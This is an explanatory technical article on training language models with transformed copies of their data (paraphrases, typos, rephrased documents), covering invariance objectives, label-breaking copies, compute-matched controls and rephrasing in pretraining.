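# Training language models on transformed copies of their data to make them robust to surface variation

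## What a transformed copy is and what it is meant to teach

Training on transformed copies is a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered versions of existing examples to the training set. For language models, the usual aim is robustness to surface variation, meaning any change in wording, format, spelling or irrelevant context that should not change the correct output. A developer alters the surface of a training example's input, keeps the target answer the same, and trains the model on both versions.

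Surface variation reduces models' accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of eight common benchmarks in ways meant to keep the right answers, and average performance fell by as much as about 21%. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points under the most harmful word-level edit (typos, say, or split words), and GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3. Those are 2025 models, and the exact figures are dated. Size alone did not seem to prevent these losses, since the large open models in the same test lost only about two points less to such edits than the small ones.

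Suppose a training set contains a multiple-choice question whose target is the letter C. Here it is with four altered versions.

| Version | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which of these animals is not a mammal? (A) dolphin (B) bat (C) penguin (D) horse | C |
| Paraphrase | Which animal on this list does not belong to the mammals? (A) dolphin (B) bat (C) penguin (D) horse | C |
| Typos | Wich of these animals is not a mamal? (A) dolphin (B) bat (C) penguin (D) horse | C |
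| New template | Options: A = dolphin; B = bat; C = penguin; D = horse. Which of these animals is not a mammal? Reply with one letter. | C |
| Irrelevant sentence | The museum closes at five on Sundays. Which of these animals is not a mammal? (A) dolphin (B) bat (C) penguin (D) horse | C |

The top row has the canonical wording. A transformation is the rule or model that turns it into one of the others: a paraphrasing model, a typo generator, a second template, or a rule that adds an unrelated sentence at the start. A transformed copy is the resulting training example, which has the altered input and the original target. The developer hopes the model will learn that the answer depends on the animals and the word "not", and that the museum's opening hours are irrelevant.

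This property is called invariance. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) defines a function f as invariant to a set of transformations if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the set and every input x. The paper's theory covers transformations that form a group, such as rotations, where every change has an exact inverse. Paraphrases and typos do not form a group, so for text the definition describes a goal and the theorems apply only loosely.

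### Two training objectives

Write x for an input, y for its target, T(x) for the transformed input and f for the model. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts the target. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. The plain objective is the average, over all training examples, of

½ ℓ(f(x), y) + ½ ℓ(f(T(x)), y)

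The alternative keeps both terms and adds a consistency penalty:

½ ℓ(f(x), y) + ½ ℓ(f(T(x)), y) + λ D(f(x), f(T(x)))

Here D measures how much the two outputs differ, and λ sets how much that difference counts. *DAIR* (Huang, Sankar and colleagues, 2021) compares the square roots of the two losses. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (Botev, Bauer and De, 2022) compares the two predicted distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over both directions. With one copy per example, either objective doubles the dataset, which also doubles the number of training steps if the number of passes is fixed.

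No term in the plain objective compares f(x) with f(T(x)), so it encourages agreement only indirectly. Botev and colleagues explain that the model has to predict the same label from every copy, and predictions that all move toward one label also move toward each other. This effect can be weak. Suppose one model gives C a probability of 0.95 on the original and 0.65 on the typo version, for an average loss of 0.24. Another gives C a probability of 0.75 both times, for a loss of 0.29. The second model is perfectly consistent, but the first has the lower loss. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 1 reverses the order, because the first model's total rises to about 0.59 (if the leftover probability is spread evenly over the wrong letters) while the second's stays at 0.29.

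The plain objective does somewhat encourage a model to give consistent answers across copies, because lowering the probability of the correct answer on one copy increases the log loss more than raising it by the same amount on another reduces it. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) shows precisely, for a simpler class of models, that training on copies averages the features of the altered versions and adds an implicit penalty on their variance. But Lyle and colleagues stress that the objective minimises an averaged loss and does not search for an invariant function. They prove that the minimum is invariant for a linear model with a strictly convex loss, under a group of linear transformations. Deep networks satisfy neither the linearity nor the convexity condition, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

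Huang and colleagues constructed a test in which plain copies fail outright. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 80% of the time and whose shape matched it 75% of the time. Each image got a copy in a random colour. In the test images, colour matched the label just 10% of the time. Accuracy was 32.7% without copies, 29.6% with plain copies and 73.1% with copies plus the penalty, close to the 75% ceiling for a classifier that relies on shape. A likely explanation is that the network could tell originals from copies and kept relying on colour in the originals. The plain objective rewards this because colour was the better clue there. A language model can probably also tell a prompt full of typos from a clean one.

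The evidence for the penalty is weaker on text. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports training a text classifier with three added copies of each example (word swaps, deletions and repetitions) and a consistency penalty. On one dataset, accuracy went from 91.6% to 90.9% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within noise. On another, consistency dropped from 66.5% to 58.8%, but this is weak evidence because the classifier was right only about a fifth of the time. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, trained a robot-control model on reworded instructions and found that adding a KL penalty gave no measurable benefit over using the copies alone. Perhaps the penalty matters most when the surface of the originals reveals the target, as colour did for the digits but ordinary differences in wording seldom do.

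### Invariance is separate from accuracy

A model that answered "B" to everything would be perfectly invariant by the formal definition, but useless. It would give the same output for all five versions of the mammal question, so its consistency penalty would be zero even though all five answers were wrong.

This is why the penalty has to be combined with an ordinary loss, and why λ cannot be too large. In a test on rotated digits, Huang and colleagues raised λ from 10 to 100, and validation accuracy fell from 84.7% to 71.0%. A robot that ignores its instruction and acts on the camera image alone is a less obvious example of the same problem as the "B" model, and it will pass any paraphrase test. Li and colleagues therefore also gave their models the wrong instruction, to see whether behaviour changed when it should.

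Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions produced no detectable change in accuracy, yet between 8% and 23% of the answers changed, because gains on some items offset losses on others. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, reports the same pattern for swaps of easily confused words such as "their" and "there". The swaps had almost no net effect on any model's score but changed around fifty of each model's answers. Reporting only mean accuracy would hide these changes, while reporting only consistency would let the model that answers "B" pass.

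### When a copy breaks its label

Both objectives take the target on trust. Whatever T does to the question, the answer on file stays C.

That trust was easier to justify in image recognition, where the method comes from. In the 1990s researchers short of training data shifted, stretched and rotated pictures while keeping the labels, and cropping, flipping and colour changes later became routine. A picture of a shoe turned by ten degrees still shows a shoe, and the angle can be as small as one likes. But the smallest edit to a text replaces a whole character or word. Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP*, point out that this discreteness rules out continuous noise and makes invariance harder to maintain. Text researchers developed cruder tools: synonym replacement, random insertion, deletion and swapping of words, and back-translation, which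 translates a sentence into another language and back. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *NL-Augmenter*, collected 117 transformations and 23 filters for selecting subsets of data, which researchers contributed as code in return for co-authorship. Contributors could tag a transformation by whether it always preserves meaning, possibly changes it or always changes it. These tags matter because some of the tools remove negations or substitute antonyms. Tran's more recent library has 68 transformations in 11 families and marks those outside natural, meaning-preserving change.

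Now suppose the paraphrasing model returns "Which of these animals counts as a mammal?" The target is still C, which is now the only wrong option of the four. Nothing in the training run reveals the error, because the loss still goes down as the model learns to pick the penguin. With enough copies of this sort, the model learns to overlook the word "not". Other transformations can cause the same problem. Changing one random letter can turn "not" into "now", and a rule that deletes short common words will delete "not" unless its designer makes an exception. Tran's version of the rule keeps question words, negations and logical words.

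It is hard to say how often copies break, partly because different groups check different things. Romanou and colleagues check whether an edit preserves the expected answer and the information needed to reach it. Using an LLM judge, plus human annotators for the riskiest edits, they found that 99.8% of cases kept all the crucial information. Tran had an LLM judge whether the meaning stayed the same, and got 100% for formatting changes and 74% for word-level edits, but from only six source texts. In a study by Li and colleagues, one author reread 240 paraphrases that an LLM judge had passed and decided that 78 of them, about a third, changed the task. This was a single annotator who knew the hypotheses and may have been strict, but a developer who relies on an LLM judge alone should still expect some broken copies to get through.

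Some of the disagreement goes back to a distinction that Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, draw between preserving meaning and preserving the label. The sentence about the museum adds to what the prompt says and leaves the answer alone. For training, the answer is what counts. (An edit that changes the answer on purpose, with a new target to match, is a different technique.)

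Transformations that risk changing a label can be more useful than safer ones. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), a survey, uses "safety" for the probability that a label survives. It reports that random swaps and deletions, which can break labels, improved models more than synonym replacement and insertion, which tend to keep them. A very safe copy may differ too little from its original to teach the model much. Feng and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which copies should differ enough from the originals to reduce the risk of overfitting but still represent the task.

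### How far the test lies from the training copies

A robustness score means little without knowing what the model saw in training. The easiest test uses trained wordings, which are phrasings or templates that also appeared in the training copies. After training on the table above, an example would be a new question about reptiles in the "Options: A = …" template. A harder test uses held-out wordings, which are new phrasings produced by a kind of change used in training, as when a developer trains on some paraphrases and tests on others. Unseen transformation types differ more from the training copies, such as typos after training on paraphrases only. Unseen tasks differ even more, as when the training copies were all quiz questions and the test rewords requests for translation.

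Even moving to held-out variants can lower accuracy considerably. Huang and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits offers an analogy. When the copies covered every angle, including the test angle, training on plain copies gave 95.8% accuracy, and adding the penalty hardly changed that. When the training images, the copies and the test images had no angles in common, plain copies gave 71.1% and copies with the penalty gave 84.1%.

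Held-out paraphrases may be an easy test if an LLM writes them. Romanou and colleagues found that LLM paraphrases hurt most models far less than typos did, and suggest that the paraphraser may standardise the language and so make some questions easier. Papers also differ in what they count as one type of edit. Tran groups typos, synonyms and British spellings together as word-level edits, whereas Romanou and colleagues keep typos and lexical paraphrases in separate categories. A claim of transfer to an unseen type therefore needs to name the edits used in training and in testing. Such claims also call for some caution, because the survey by Wang and colleagues cites several earlier studies in which language models failed to generalise to adversarial patterns absent from training.

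The clearest evidence on whether invariance carries over to unfamiliar data again comes from images. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. As training went on, the networks' predictions became steadier across rotations of digits but less steady across rotations of clothing pictures. The networks had learned that rotation doesn't matter for digits, which is narrower than the intended lesson. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found more hopefully that invariance learned from copies extends mildly to unfamiliar images, though it still recommends building the symmetry into the network where invariance is critical. Engineers can do that for rotation because it has an exact formula, which paraphrase lacks.

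## Noisy copies in linear regression: what extra copies do to training steps

Adding a transformed copy of every example to a dataset doubles the number of training steps if the number of epochs (full passes over the dataset) stays the same. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 examples in batches of 100 for three epochs. The model updates its weights once per batch, so each epoch takes 100 steps and the run takes 300. With the copies, each epoch takes 200 steps and the run takes 600. If the model trained with copies handles typos better, the copies may have taught it to ignore typos, or it may just have benefited from the 300 extra updates.

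The developer could arrange the same data in other ways. If copies are about as long as originals, the number of examples processed is a fair measure of compute.

| Training run | Steps | Examples processed | Times each original is seen | Times each copy is seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only, three epochs | 300 | 30,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Doubled dataset, three epochs | 600 | 60,000 | 3 | 3 |
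| Doubled dataset, stopped at 300 steps | 300 | 30,000 | 1.5 on average | 1.5 on average |
| Replacement of every original | 300 | 30,000 | 0 | 3 |
| Batches of 200, each original beside its copy | 300 | 60,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Originals only, six epochs | 600 | 60,000 | 6 | 0 |

No arrangement keeps the number of steps, the compute and the model's exposure to the originals all constant. Stopping at 300 steps keeps steps and compute the same but halves exposure to the originals. (The developer also has to plan the run for 300 steps, because most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end and cutting a 600-step run in half would skip that part.) Full replacement removes the canonical wording. Batches of 200 keep the number of steps the same but double the compute.

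The table also leaves out the compute needed to make the copies, which is trivial for a typo generator but can be large for a paraphrasing model. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise excludes paraphrase generation from its training compute, on the grounds that this work can happen outside the training loop.

### The derivation

Hagiwara (2022), in *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies*, worked out what extra copies do in linear regression, a model simple enough to follow term by term. Linear regression predicts each target as a weighted sum of input numbers. Let X be a table with one row for each of n examples, y the list of targets and w the list of weights. The summed squared error is

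S(w) = ‖y − Xw‖²

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient of this error from w, where η is the learning rate. A noisy copy of the dataset keeps y and changes X to X + U, where the entries of U are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance τ²/n. Hagiwara uses K such copies and draws new noise for each at every epoch.

The error on one copy expands to

‖y − (X + U)w‖² = S(w) − 2(y − Xw)·Uw + ‖Uw‖²

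The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. In the last term, each of the n entries of Uw has variance (τ²/n)‖w‖², so together they average τ²‖w‖². The expected error on a copy is therefore the original error plus τ²‖w‖². Adding up the originals and K copies gives

(K + 1) S(w) + Kτ²‖w‖² = (K + 1) [ S(w) + K/(K + 1) · τ²‖w‖² ]

The expression in square brackets is the ridge regression loss, which discourages large weights by adding a penalty λ‖w‖², with λ = Kτ²/(K + 1). The factor K + 1 in front multiplies every gradient, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate from η to (K + 1)η.

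Now suppose the developer averages the error over all examples instead of summing it, and still computes each update from the full dataset. The average divides by (K + 1)n, so the factor K + 1 cancels:

S(w)/n + K/(K + 1) · (τ²/n)‖w‖²

The penalty remains, but the speed-up is gone. Each update still takes K + 1 times as much compute, but it moves the weights no further than before.

Deep learning normally uses the average error over a small batch, and the speed-up returns in that setting. An epoch contains K + 1 times as many steps, each no larger than before. On a batch from a noisy copy, the expected gradient equals the gradient on the matching original batch plus 2τ²w/n. If η is small, the weights barely change within an epoch, so the K + 1 passes move them in nearly the same direction and their effects add up. One epoch then has about the same effect as an epoch of ridge regression on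 the originals with learning rate (K + 1)η and λ = Kτ²/((K + 1)n). Hagiwara derives this approximation by dropping the terms that contain η².

With one copy per example, K = 1, the results are:

| Error being minimized | Effective learning rate | Ridge penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the full dataset | 2η | τ²/2 |
| Mean over the full dataset | η | τ²/(2n) |
| Mean over mini-batches | 2η | τ²/(2n) |

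The 2η in the bottom row is the same thing as the 600 steps of the doubled dataset.

### More training and regularization

When τ is zero, the copies are exact duplicates, so the penalty vanishes but the factor K + 1 remains. The unchanged part of each copy therefore acts as more training, and only the noise regularizes, which means it limits how much the model fits accidents of the data. Hagiwara stresses that these are the only two effects in linear regression.

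The two effects also grow at different rates. Going from one copy to nine multiplies the penalty by 1.8 (from one half to nine tenths of τ²/n) and the effective learning rate in mini-batch training by five. The penalty stays below twice its value at K = 1, however many copies the developer adds. If a study reports steady gains from adding copies, there is therefore some reason to suspect that the extra training steps cause them.

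By the same algebra, the doubled dataset stopped at 300 steps and the batches of 200 both get the penalty τ²/(2n) with no extra steps. Full replacement also needs no extra steps, and it gets τ²/n because every step includes noise. Regularization alone would therefore favor replacement, but in image classifiers the originals seem to contribute something that the linear model misses. *Data-Efficient Augmentation for Training Neural Networks* (Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that appending one transformed copy often works much better than training on two transformed copies in place of the original, at the same compute. Appending can greatly lengthen training, though, and one method that also searches for the hardest transformations made it 13 times longer.

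Hagiwara added the analysis of training speed, but the regularizing half of the result is much older. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed, as *Quantum machine learning* (2017) summarizes it, that training a neural network on noisy inputs with squared error is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization on clean inputs, up to the order of the noise variance. Tikhonov regularization adds a term to the loss that *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) describes as encoding a notion of smoothness, meaning that the network's output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. The simplest case is ridge regression, for a linear model, where *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that the equivalence is exact.

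Hagiwara also trained small neural networks on two real datasets, on cars' fuel consumption and energy use in the steel industry, with two copies of each example. As in the linear case, the copies had a regularizing effect with both full batches and mini-batches, but sped up training only with mini-batches. The curves measured training error, so they support the account of how training proceeds but don't show whether the copies improved predictions on new data.

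### Copies made once and copies made afresh

The derivation averages over noise that is independent of the current weights, so Hagiwara draws new noise every epoch. Developers more often make their copies once and reuse them, which means that after the first epoch the weights depend on the noise and the averaging argument fails. In a test with 20 examples, 15 weights and four copies, fixed copies followed the ridge curve early in training and drifted from it later, though their regularizing effect stayed close to that of copies redrawn every epoch.

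With 100 weights and the same 20 examples, fixed and fresh copies behaved very differently. Two fixed copies plus the originals make 60 rows, which 100 weights can fit exactly. An exact fit requires Uw = 0 for both copies, so the weights can have no component along the 40 noise directions, but the noise doesn't penalize them in any other direction. Fresh noise points in new directions every epoch, so over time it penalizes all directions equally, as ridge regression does.

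Language models usually have far more weights than a fine-tuning set has examples, and stored paraphrases are fixed copies. By analogy with linear regression, a model may learn to ignore those particular rewordings while remaining sensitive to others. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to test on held-out wordings.

Fresh noise can help a language model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model for many epochs on only 75 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Without noise, its loss on held-out text reached a low of 4.015 in epoch 16 and then rose steadily. When the training code replaced a random 15% of the input tokens with other tokens, chosen anew each time, and left the targets unchanged, the loss fell to 3.841 in epoch 28. Longer training cannot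 explain the gain, because it made the model without noise worse. The noise seems to have regularized the model much as the linear theory would suggest. However, the test text was clean, so the lower loss is little evidence of robustness to typos.

### What does not carry over to text

Hagiwara's noise has mean zero and is unrelated to the input, but text edits have neither property. Every time a typo generator turns "mammal" into "mamal", it shifts the model's input in the same direction, so the middle term of the expansion no longer averages to zero. The copies then change what the model fits as well as how strongly the penalty constrains it. The developer may want this, since the model can learn that "mamal" means "mammal", which has little to do with small weights.

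Even random deletion, the text edit that most resembles noise, gives a different penalty from ridge regression. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* analyses dropout, which randomly sets input features to zero. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, the penalty on each weight depends on how large its feature is in the data and how uncertain the model is about the examples that contain it, whereas ridge regression treats all weights alike. The theory also extends somewhat beyond linear models. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) covers a random feature model, in which a fixed random layer feeds a trained linear one, and Hagiwara points out that the penalty there takes a different form.

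Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Doubling the loss doubles both the gradient and the estimate, so the speed-up from a summed error almost disappears. The speed-up from mini-batches remains, because it comes from taking more steps, and each step still moves the weights by roughly the learning rate. The division also rescales the noise penalty separately for each weight, so the penalty no longer shrinks the weights as ridge regression does. The extra training is therefore the part of Hagiwara's result that carries over best to a doubled dataset of text.

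### Several versions in one step

Putting an original and its copies in the same batch avoids some of these problems, at least if the batch can grow. *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (Fort, Brock and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful study of this, though it uses images. It distinguishes between two effects of random crops and flips, which change the average gradient and also make the gradient noisier. Using several versions of each image per step keeps the changed average and reduces the extra noise.

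Fort and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each setting. With 64 distinct images per step, 16 versions of each gave 74.3% accuracy on a standard test after 128 epochs, one version gave 74.1% after 256, and no augmentation gave 61.4%. Nearly all the benefit came from the changed average. Using 16 versions instead of one halved the steps but took eight times the compute. When the batch size stayed at 1,024, so that more versions meant fewer distinct images, four versions gave 73.7% and one gave 72.1%, and four needed no more updates than one. *MultiGrain* (2019) had already reported a gain from repeating images within a batch of unchanged size. In small batches, Fort and colleagues found that using many versions usually took more updates before it helped.

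In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models by presenting each training question as text, synthetic speech and a picture of the printed words, and combining the three losses into one update. Their theory explains why a changed copy might help more than a duplicate. It divides the gradient for a question into a content part, which all versions share, and a surface part, which is specific to each version. Suppose the content part has length one and the surface parts are at right angles to one another, each with squared length σ². The smallest weight change that improves the answer equally on all V versions then gets a fraction V/(V + σ²) of its effect from content. With σ² = 1, that fraction is a half for one version, two thirds for two and three quarters for three. An exact duplicate has the same surface part as its original,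 so it leaves the fraction at a half. As in Hagiwara's analysis, any benefit of a copy beyond extra training comes from how it differs from the original.

The argument treats the model as linear near its starting weights. Measured gradients fit this argument loosely. In the middle of training, gradients for two versions of the same fact had an average similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.01 for different facts.

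The researchers then tested the model on paraphrased questions that it had not seen in training. The average overlap with the correct answers was 42.3% after training on the original text alone and 54.6% after adding one paraphrase per question. Training on three versions together gave 50.7% with equal weights and 57.5% when the worst-handled version counted most. These gains are large, but the runs did not have the same number of training steps. The team kept the batch at 12 inputs, so with three versions each batch held only four distinct questions, and an epoch took three times as many steps. Every run used the same early-stopping rule, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the cap of 12 epochs allowed the model trained on the original text alone a third as many updates as the models trained on three versions.

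### Why a doubled dataset needs a matched control

Extra training steps can account for almost all of a reported gain. Brundage (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, trained a model to find names, dates and other identifiers in 1,249 veterinary notes, with and without synthetic notes written by a language model. The synthetic notes were new notes based on real ones, so they differ more from the originals than transformed copies do. With a fixed number of epochs, F1, a score that combines missed identifiers and false alarms, rose from 0.830 to 0.890 when synthetic notes made up about 90% of the data. By the settings Brundage gives, that raised the maximum number of steps from roughly 630 to 5,800. When Brundage instead trained every model for exactly 4,000 steps, real notes alone scored 0.886, an even mix scored 0.895, and the 90% mix, previously the best, scored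 lowest at 0.865. Longer training on the real notes alone had reproduced 0.056 of the 0.060 gain.

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, tested the idea by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, on five classification tasks with about 20 training examples each, adding ten copies of every example. The average score was 57.6 with unmodified copies, 57.8 with random word edits, 57.4 with back-translation, 55.9 with paraphrases from GPT-3.5, and 56.6 with no copies. The baseline without copies did so well because the researchers stopped training only after 50 epochs without improvement. On one of the tasks, better fine-tuning alone raised an earlier study's baseline from 48.6 to 66.8. Piedboeuf and Langlais conclude that older augmentation methods had mostly made up for stopping baseline training too early.

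Plain duplicates do not always work as well as altered copies. In *Raw Data Matters* (2025), which adapts image-and-text models to new categories, replacing five altered versions of each picture with five duplicates gave marginal gains or made results worse. *SignNet-1M* (2026) found a mixture of the two effects in sign language translation. Compared by epoch, runs with more augmentation always did better. At equal computing time the curves largely overlapped, but the run with the most augmentation kept improving after the others levelled off and finished highest.

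A developer therefore cannot tell from the size of the dataset which effect is at work. For the doubled dataset at the start of this section, the matched control trains on the originals for six epochs, with the same 600 steps and the same learning-rate schedule. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) uses this kind of control at a much larger scale. Its baseline repeats 10 billion tokens to reach the same total of 200 billion training tokens. With batches of 200, duplicates would leave the average gradient unchanged, so the original 300-step run already matches the number of updates. A control with equal compute would fill each batch with 200 different originals.

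Six epochs on the same examples may be too many, as Chen and colleagues' model without noise shows. An overfitted control makes the copies look better than they are, so the developer should also report the control's results at its best checkpoint. The developer should test the control on altered inputs too. Piedboeuf and Langlais measured accuracy on ordinary test sentences, where duplicates and edited copies can tie even if only the edited copies help with typos. At least one experiment with reworded robot instructions includes a control for extra training, but at least one comparison of prompt templates in instruction tuning does not. Suppose accuracy on misspelled questions is 70% after the original run, 76% after training on the doubled dataset and 75% after six epochs on the originals. Without the control, the developer would have attributed the full six-point gain to the copies, when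 they account for only one point of it.

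## Rephrased documents compared with repeated ones in pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The documents have no separate target answers, so rephrasing one changes both the input and what the model must predict, while the facts should stay the same. Because good text is scarce, developers often train on the same documents several times. The practical question is whether a model would learn more from a tenth pass over an article if the article were reworded.

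The most direct test is in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model. The team trained an early checkpoint on the same encyclopedic text in three ways, then measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.76%, ten passes over a single rephrasing gave 27.39%, and one pass over each of ten different rephrasings gave 28.94%.

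All three runs had ten passes, so they should have had about the same number of training steps if the rephrasings were about as long as the originals. Variety may explain only part of the 5.2-point gain, because training on a single rephrasing ten times already scored 3.6 points higher than training on the original text ten times. Perhaps the rephrasing stated the facts more clearly, or the rephrasing model added knowledge of its own. Going from one rephrasing to ten added the other 1.6 points, but the report gives only one score per method, so the variation between runs is unknown.

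Ten exact passes is also a fairly weak baseline. *Beyond Repetition* (2025) reports that earlier work found up to four epochs on repeated text to be as good as training on new text, with no benefit from further repetition. The gap between rephrasing and repetition might be smaller at three or four passes. Kimi Team rephrased its other large knowledge corpora at most twice.

SimpleQA measures whether a model can recall a fact when a question words it differently from the source, which is only one kind of robustness to surface variation. None of the experiments in this section used test questions with misspellings or added irrelevant sentences, so a better score here is no evidence that a model will handle typos.

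### Why a model can recite a fact but fail to answer a question about it

An earlier experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) suggests what varied wording adds. The pretraining data described 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Each biography had six sentences, one per fact, and each sentence came from a pool of about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models from scratch on everyone's biographies, fine-tuned them on six questions about each person in one half, and tested them on the same questions about the other half. The question wording was therefore familiar, and the difficulty was in answering from biographies seen only in pretraining.

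| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person had memorized the text. They predicted the first token of a fact with over 99% accuracy when given the words before it. Extra training does not explain the differences in the table, because Allen-Zhu and Li used the same architecture and training settings for every dataset. Even a model more than five times as large could not answer the questions after 1,350 passes over the single biographies.

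The second row matters for anyone who plans to replace each document with one rephrasing. That dataset was varied overall, since different people's biographies used different sentences in different orders, but each person's facts appeared in only one form. Accuracy was even lower than with a fixed order, so the variety has to be among versions of the same fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li then used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal states. They ran biographies through the pretrained models and tried to predict all six facts at each point in the text. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently stored the employer as the continuation of the facts before it, such as the birth date and university.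 In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, the probe predicted all six facts almost perfectly before the first of them appeared, when the model had read little more than the person's name.

The accuracy of a second probe, which received only the name, closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. This makes sense because a question supplies the name but none of the other facts. It also fits the one partial success of the model trained on single biographies, which answered 33% of questions about birth dates, since the birth date always came right after the name. An exact copy reinforces the same series of facts, whereas a reworded and reordered copy makes the earlier facts a poor guide to the next one and leaves the name as the best predictor.

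This benefit doesn't require rephrasing every document. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. In another experiment, they added 100,000 new people with five varied biographies each, and accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text instead did not have this effect.

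Rote repetition can also work in some settings. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had eight language models memorize pairs of names and facts joined by a meaningless token. After fine-tuning on a small set of meaningful prompts, the models could retrieve the facts through those prompts. This does not necessarily contradict the biography results. The pairs had no other facts between the name and the answer, so the models had no misleading series of facts to learn.

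Paraphrasing facts does not reliably make a model retain them longer than repeating them verbatim. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) measured how fast a one-billion-parameter model forgot newly inserted facts. Late in pretraining, it forgot paraphrased facts more slowly than exactly duplicated ones, with decay constants of 0.15 and 0.24 respectively on questions that required combining facts. At an earlier checkpoint, both constants were 0.19 on those questions, and the model forgot paraphrased facts slightly faster on simpler ones.

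### Rephrasing web text

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early large-scale test in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had Mistral 7B, an open model, rephrase web pages in set styles, such as a Wikipedia article or a series of questions and answers. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters for 300,000 steps on 300 billion tokens in total. Models trained on 85 billion tokens of original text averaged 47.4% on eight general benchmarks. Adding an equal number of rephrasings to the same original documents raised the average to 49.4%, with the same number of steps and training tokens.

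Avoiding repetition probably explains little of the gain. The model without rephrasings made about three and a half passes over its documents, and doubling the number of distinct documents at the same number of steps left its score at 47.3%. The style of the rephrasings seems to have mattered more. In a smaller comparison with 35 billion original tokens, adding question-and-answer rephrasings gave 48.4% and adding Wikipedia-style ones gave 46.7%. The benchmarks consist of questions, so the question-and-answer style was also closer to the test. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) similarly found that structured teaching formats worked better than simple paraphrase. These formats change much more than the wording, so their gains are weaker evidence of what an ordinary paraphrase adds.

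Maini and colleagues also compared rephrasing with random edits. They trained models with 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens from a pool of about 1.5 billion, or around ten passes. Models trained with synonym replacement or random deletion were much worse at predicting a varied collection of text than models trained with rephrasings mixed in.

Rephrased text may be too clean to prepare a model well for messy input. Maini and colleagues kept the originals in the mix partly so that the model would still see typos and linguistic errors. When they trained on rephrasings alone, predictions got worse on many kinds of text, especially those with unusual symbols and markup. Later work supports keeping some original text but disagrees about how much. According to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), *Demystifying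 Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the best mixtures were near 30% rephrased text and that rephrasings alone were worse than natural text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found gains at every share from 10% to 90%, with a peak between 60% and 80%.

### The cost of generating the copies

Training on rephrased documents can take much more total compute than training on repeated ones for the same number of steps, because the rephrasings must first be generated. Maini and colleagues estimated that generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours, while training one 1.3-billion-parameter model took about 6,000, though the training speed they give implies closer to 11,000. By either figure, generation took at least twice as many GPU-hours as training. They point out that a developer can reuse the rephrasings for many models and generate them on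 idle machines, and that a smaller rephrasing model was three times faster and gave similar results.

Generation takes a smaller share of total compute as the trained model grows. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the whole generation process took 26.7% for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

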